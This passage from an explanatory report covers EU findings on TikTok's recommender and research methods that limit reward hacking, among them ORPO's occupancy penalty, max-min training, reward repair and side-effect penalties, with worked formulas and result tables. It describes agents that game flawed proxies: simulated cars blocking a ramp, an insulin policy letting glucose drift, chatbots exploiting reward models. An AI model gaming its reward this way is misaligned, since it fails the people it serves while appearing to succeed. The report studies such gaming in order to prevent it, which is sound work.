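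A third case, in November, concerned the recommender's choice of videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which users who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of the same. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

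Removing viewing time would stop the recommender from treating a distressed user's attention as a request for more similar videos. But it would remove the signal that YouTube used to reduce clickbait. Few people use explicit controls, so TikTok would probably have to predict most users' preferences from the few who do, much as Facebook did with dismissed posts. It is uncertain whether this would reduce harm, so the proposed regular testing is particularly important.

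All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. By early December 2026, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the Act but fined only three companies: Temu, AliExpress and X. InSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that critics consider the Commission too hesitant, and that the Commission says its decisions have to stand up in court. That may be difficult in the case against Meta, since Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the case's legal basis contestable.

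Even if courts upheld all three findings, those findings would establish only that the companies had not adequately assessed or reduced risks. That is easier to prove than how much harm a recommender caused. Measuring that harm would require randomised comparisons of outcomes such as sleep or mood, which the platforms are best placed to run.

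## Limiting how far a flawed reward is optimised

Tests and audits find harm that an agent has already learned to cause. Designers can instead assume from the start that the reward is flawed and limit how far training optimises it. The best-developed methods keep the agent close to behaviour that people already accept.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Automated cars that park on a ramp to raise average speed are doing something that human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise an agent for spending time in situations that the base policy rarely visits. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), looks for the policy π that maximises

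J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's occupancy measure μ departs from the base policy's, μ_base:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_base)² / μ_base

The sum covers every combination of situation and action. Because each term is divided by μ_base, a departure of a given size adds more to the sum where the base policy seldom goes. Suppose cars under the base policy stand still on the ramp 0.1 per cent of the time, and treat everything else they do as a single situation. A policy that doubles this to 0.2 per cent has a √χ² of 0.03, while one that leaves cars standing there half the time has a √χ² of 15.8.

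The strength of the penalty depends on how good the proxy is:

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward there. A perfect proxy, with r = 1, needs no penalty. When r is 0.8, λ is 0.6σ, so leaving cars on the ramp half the time pays only if it raises the proxy by more than about 9.5 standard deviations.

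### Where the guarantee comes from

Put both rewards on a scale where they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then a mixture of the true reward and an error:

proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (error)

The error also has a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with the true reward as long as the agent behaves like the base policy. A new policy can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by seeking out situations where the error is large. However, it can raise the average error by at most √χ². Rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee:

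gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and a policy's √χ² from the base is 0.5. If the policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations, it must raise the true reward by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by only 0.2, the lower bound is −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base.

The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so it scores zero on the right-hand side. The policy that maximises ORPO's objective must therefore score at least zero, so it cannot earn less true reward than the base policy. This rules out reward hacking but does not guarantee an improvement.

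The guarantee holds only if the designer knows r, or at least does not overestimate it, and training finds a policy close to the best one. The agent must also stay within situations that the base policy enters, because the correlation gives no information about the true reward elsewhere.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Companies that train chatbots already use a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probabilities that the new and old policies assign to each action in the situations the new policy encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on differences in actions can guarantee anything about the true reward.

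Small differences between actions add up over time, which is also the problem with detectors that compare actions one moment at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward penalised the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions looked similar, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure directly reflects the abnormal glucose levels.

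Designers could also apply the KL divergence to occupancy measures, but it penalises extreme departures much less heavily than χ² does. KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the new and old policies visit a situation, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself.

A highway has too many possible situations to count visits to each one, so ORPO estimates the ratio μ/μ_base with a second neural network, called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to classify examples of driving by which of the two policies produced them. If it learns perfectly, its output d is the logarithm of the ratio, so e^d is the ratio. During training, ORPO subtracts an amount proportional to e^d from each reward.

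In the ramp example, the policy that leaves cars standing half the time does so 500 times as often as the base policy, so its penalty in that situation is 500 times the penalty in a situation that both policies visit equally often. This ratio changes as the agent's behaviour changes, so training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

### Results on the highway and elsewhere

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the highway merge, pandemic restrictions and the insulin pump. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (less negative is better).

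| Training | Highway (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with ORPO | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

On the highway, ORPO prevented the hacking and achieved 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true reward. The ordinary KL penalty on actions has no guarantee but still achieved 70 per cent, so the theoretical difference between the penalties mattered less there than one might expect. It mattered much more for insulin, where ORPO achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement and the action penalty achieved none.

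In the pandemic simulation, ORPO captured only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The best policies there may be very different from the base policy. If so, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also keeps the agent from reaching them.

These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a range of values for λ and reported the one that earned the most true reward. Choosing λ this way requires measuring the true reward, and a designer who could do that could train on it directly. ORPO performed well over a wider range of values than the action penalties did, so it is probably safer for a designer who has to guess λ.

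### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu and colleagues therefore use robust max-min optimisation to train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards would be worst for it. They derive a formula for that worst reward, which is lowest for whatever the agent does much more often than the base policy, after allowing for the correlation with the proxy.

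On the same scale as before, the worst reward gives a policy a gain of

r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

For the policy in the earlier example, the max-min formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × √(0.25 − 0.16) = 0.14, slightly higher than ORPO's 0.125. The max-min formula is exact, whereas ORPO's is only a lower limit. However, both are positive only when the gain in proxy exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², so they certify the same policies as better than the base. Training with the max-min formula can still lead to a different policy.

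Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the highway merge, using a scale on which the base policy scores zero.

| | True reward | Reward in the worst case | Time in situations new to the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 | 0.04% |
| ORPO with a better-trained discriminator | 10.3 | −13,500 | 0.02% |
| Max-min | 12.7 | −268 | 0% |
| Linear max-min | 16.5 | −11,900 | 0% |

ORPO's original discriminator was trained too little to estimate the ratio accurately, and the cars still spent a small part of their time in situations that the base policy never produced. ORPO's guarantee does not formally cover a policy that does this. Training the discriminator more reduced the problem but also lowered the true reward, so ORPO's good result on the highway may have come partly from enforcing its penalty loosely.

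The max-min policy did far better than ORPO in the worst case but lost about a quarter of the true reward. The base policy, which imitates human drivers, scores zero in the worst case by construction because it doesn't depart from itself. By the method's own objective, it would have been better than any policy in the table.

Training also failed to find the best policy for the assumed correlation. In the worst case at r = 0.9, the policy trained for that correlation scored about −9,300, while the one trained for r = 0.3 scored −22. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r when the real value is unknown. They chose r by picking the value whose policy did best in the worst case and, unlike Laidlaw and colleagues, did not use the true reward.

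A worst case this broad includes rewards that nobody would want. The linear version of the method narrows it by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. On the highway, the features were speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between cars). The linear method's policy beat the base policy by 0.20 even in this narrower worst case, and was the only one to do so. The figure fell to −0.12 when Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time, which the true reward uses, so the policy was assured of beating the base policy only when the feature list left out commute time.

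Engineers are meant to use the weights in the worst-case reward to identify which features an agent is exploiting. During training, acceleration had the largest weight, and the weight on headway shrank almost to zero. In the final evaluation, headway had the largest weight for most policies and acceleration the smallest. An engineer would not know which feature to fix, and neither feature is the known flaw, which is the use of speed in place of commute time. The method can only assign weights to features on its list, so it cannot identify a missing one.

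The evidence for the method's general robustness is better. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights at each level of correlation and scored every policy on all of them. At most levels, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the least variation.

### Repairing the reward

All these methods leave the faulty reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes correcting it from people's judgements, in the form

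repaired reward = proxy + correction

where the correction is a neural network that initially outputs zero. The agent trains on the current reward. People then compare runs of the agent with runs of a reference policy and say which of each pair they prefer. The correction learns from their answers, the agent trains again on the repaired reward, and the cycle repeats.

The method assumes that people choose run A over run B with probability

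1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

where A and B stand for the runs' total rewards. If A's total is higher by 2, people should prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the correction until these probabilities fit the answers.

Suppose the average-speed proxy gives a run with a blocked ramp 3 points more than a run in which the cars merge, but people prefer the merging. To reverse this ranking, the correction must raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for blocking by more than 3 points in total. The method favours lowering the reward for blocking, because reward hacking usually involves a proxy that gives too much reward for something bad. When the researchers removed this preference, the repaired reward was too high for the reference policy's mediocre actions, and results became worse and less stable. The method also changes the reward as little as possible on runs that the proxy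 already ranked correctly.

In theory, an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of runs and never make mistakes. It also assumes that they judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones, but people watching a whole run may judge it by its outcome.

Tested on the same simulations, with three training runs for each, the method beat the reference policy in all of them. In every simulation except the highway merge, it also did significantly better than all the alternatives at some stage of training. In the highway merge, after two rounds of repair, it only matched an ordinary method that learns a reward from scratch.

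A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, because expert judgements would have cost too much. A person watching 300 steps of highway traffic might easily prefer the run with the blocked ramp, since most of the cars on the screen are moving faster. A computer can add up everyone's travel time more reliably than a person can judge it by eye, so human comparisons would be more useful for deciding how much weight to give gentle acceleration or a few long waits.

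The repaired reward still worked on the highway when the researchers trained agents on it for longer, but in the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made the true reward fall again.

### Penalties for harm to others

A designer can also penalise side effects without knowing exactly which ones to expect. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the agent some additional goals that it never has to pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

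reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the agent could still earn on additional goal i after taking action a in state s, which the penalty compares with the return after doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer achieve any goal that involves an intact vase, so it is penalised even if nobody mentioned vases. Turner and colleagues later tested the method in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated additional goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

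At a junction, the additional goals could include keeping the next road clear. A signal that filled that road would lose the ability to keep it clear, so it would be penalised before the queue reached a side street. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a signal, since leaving the lights as they are also keeps some road users waiting. The penalty also applies to beneficial changes, and it protects the agent's own ability to achieve the goals, so residents' sleep would count only if one of those goals happened to depend on it.

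In *Be Considerate* (2022), Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an agent a reward that includes the returns other agents can expect to earn after it has acted. Like a difference reward, this makes the agent account for harm to others, but it is based on what they will still be able to do later. An automated car, for example, would have a reason to stop where the cars behind can still get past. In simple grid worlds, the agents ranged from selfish to selfless depending on the weight the researchers gave to others.

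The agent needs some estimate of what the others want, which is fairly easy for drivers, who mostly want to arrive, and much harder for people mocked in a video. The evidence for both methods comes from small artificial worlds, so it is unclear how well either would work on a city's roads.

### Hard limits

Another way to restrain an agent is to set a limit that it may not exceed, whatever the reward:

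maximise J(π, proxy) subject to cost(π) ≤ limit

One common algorithm turns the limit into a penalty and raises the penalty for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. In other systems, a separate controller overrides the agent, as in Koohy and colleagues' signals, where it enforces minimum green times.

Limits work well against foreseen harms. In the I-24 project, a rule that made the car speed up when the gap grew too large kept it from saving fuel by stopping. A 60-second limit on waits at the ramp would prevent automated cars from blocking it forever. But an agent with an average-speed reward would still gain by holding cars for 59 seconds, because the limit doesn't remove the incentive to hold them.

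Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints. This is true, but constraints are often easier to specify. A city may be unsure how many seconds of delay on a side street are worth one second on the main road, but certain that nobody should wait ten minutes at a red light.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes trusting a reward less where it is uncertain. The agent divides each action's estimated value by a number that grows with the disagreement among several value networks and among human raters. In a 10 × 10 grid with deceptive rewards, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent compared with a standard agent.

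The evidence is too weak to rely on. The raters were three programs that Singha designed to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement marked the places the agent had to avoid. Even then, in the smallest grid, the agent's true return improved only from −19.8 to −4.0.

The formula also favours uncertainty instead of penalising it when values are negative, as they usually are in traffic, where rewards count delay. Suppose one action has a value of −10 and no uncertainty, while another has a value of −12 and enough uncertainty to double the divisor. The second then scores −6, so the agent prefers it. Disagreement also would not reveal the problem on the ramp, because every sensor can give exactly the same average speed.

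### Recommenders with a harmful starting point

None of the experiments on ORPO, max-min training or reward repair involved a recommender. The closest evidence comes from chatbots, which Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the scores of a small reward model, using a larger model's scores as the true reward. The base chatbot's true reward was 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the χ² penalty to 16.9.

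For a chatbot that receives a single score for each answer, or a recommender that predicts only the next click, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy because each choice counts separately. Only an agent that plans over many visits needs the more complicated occupancy penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger model's scores because they found that an agent could hack those too.

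The choice of base policy is a more serious obstacle. The easiest choice for a company would be its existing ranking, which may already promote bait or outrage. ORPO would then guarantee only that the new ranking is no worse than the old one.

The penalty would also discourage improvement. Suppose bait makes up 30 per cent of what the existing ranking shows, and consider only the split between bait and honest videos. Removing all the bait and doubling it to 60 per cent both give a √χ² of 0.65. Since the penalty is the same, the choice between them depends on the proxy, and a proxy based on clicks would favour more bait.

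A company could choose a better base, such as a newest-first feed, but it would then need surveys to measure how well engagement tracks satisfaction among the items in that feed. It could also train the ranking on predicted survey answers, with the real answers as the true reward. If the predictions were as weak as those in Cunningham and colleagues' example, r would be about 0.2 and √(1 − r²) would be 0.98. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ², so the guarantee would hold only for policies that achieve at least 98 per cent of the largest possible proxy gain for their distance from the base. At r = 0.8, the threshold would be 60 per cent. Random variation in people's answers probably makes the measured correlation lower than the real one, but a guarantee based on a proxy this weak would cover very few useful changes.

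The guarantee also excludes anything the base policy never does. Taken literally, it would not cover recommending any video uploaded after the base policy's records end. A discriminator could use a video's subject and length instead of its identity, and treat a new cookery video like the old ones. But it would then miss whatever is new about the video, including a new kind of bait.

In principle, ORPO can also discourage a recommender from changing users' tastes, because the occupancy measure includes users' states of mind. If the base policy rarely turns people into conspiracy theorists, a policy that often does so has a different occupancy measure. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts. But the discriminator can observe only what users do, so it would miss a change that leaves their recorded behaviour looking ordinary.

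A comparison with last year's records could also penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. During an election, for example, many users watch more political videos, and the comparison would penalise the agent for showing them. A platform could avoid this by keeping a holdout group on the base policy, which would supply a comparison from the same weeks.

Reward repair depends less on having a good reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was an untrained network that acted more or less at random, so a platform could use it without treating its existing ranking as a standard. However, it needs people to compare whole runs. For a recommender that plans over months, a run is months of one person's viewing, and nobody can live through two versions of the same months to compare them. Users could compare shorter samples, but these would reveal little about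 slow changes in taste. If a recommender has already changed someone's tastes, that person's comparisons will reflect the new tastes, and the repaired reward will favour more of whatever caused the change.
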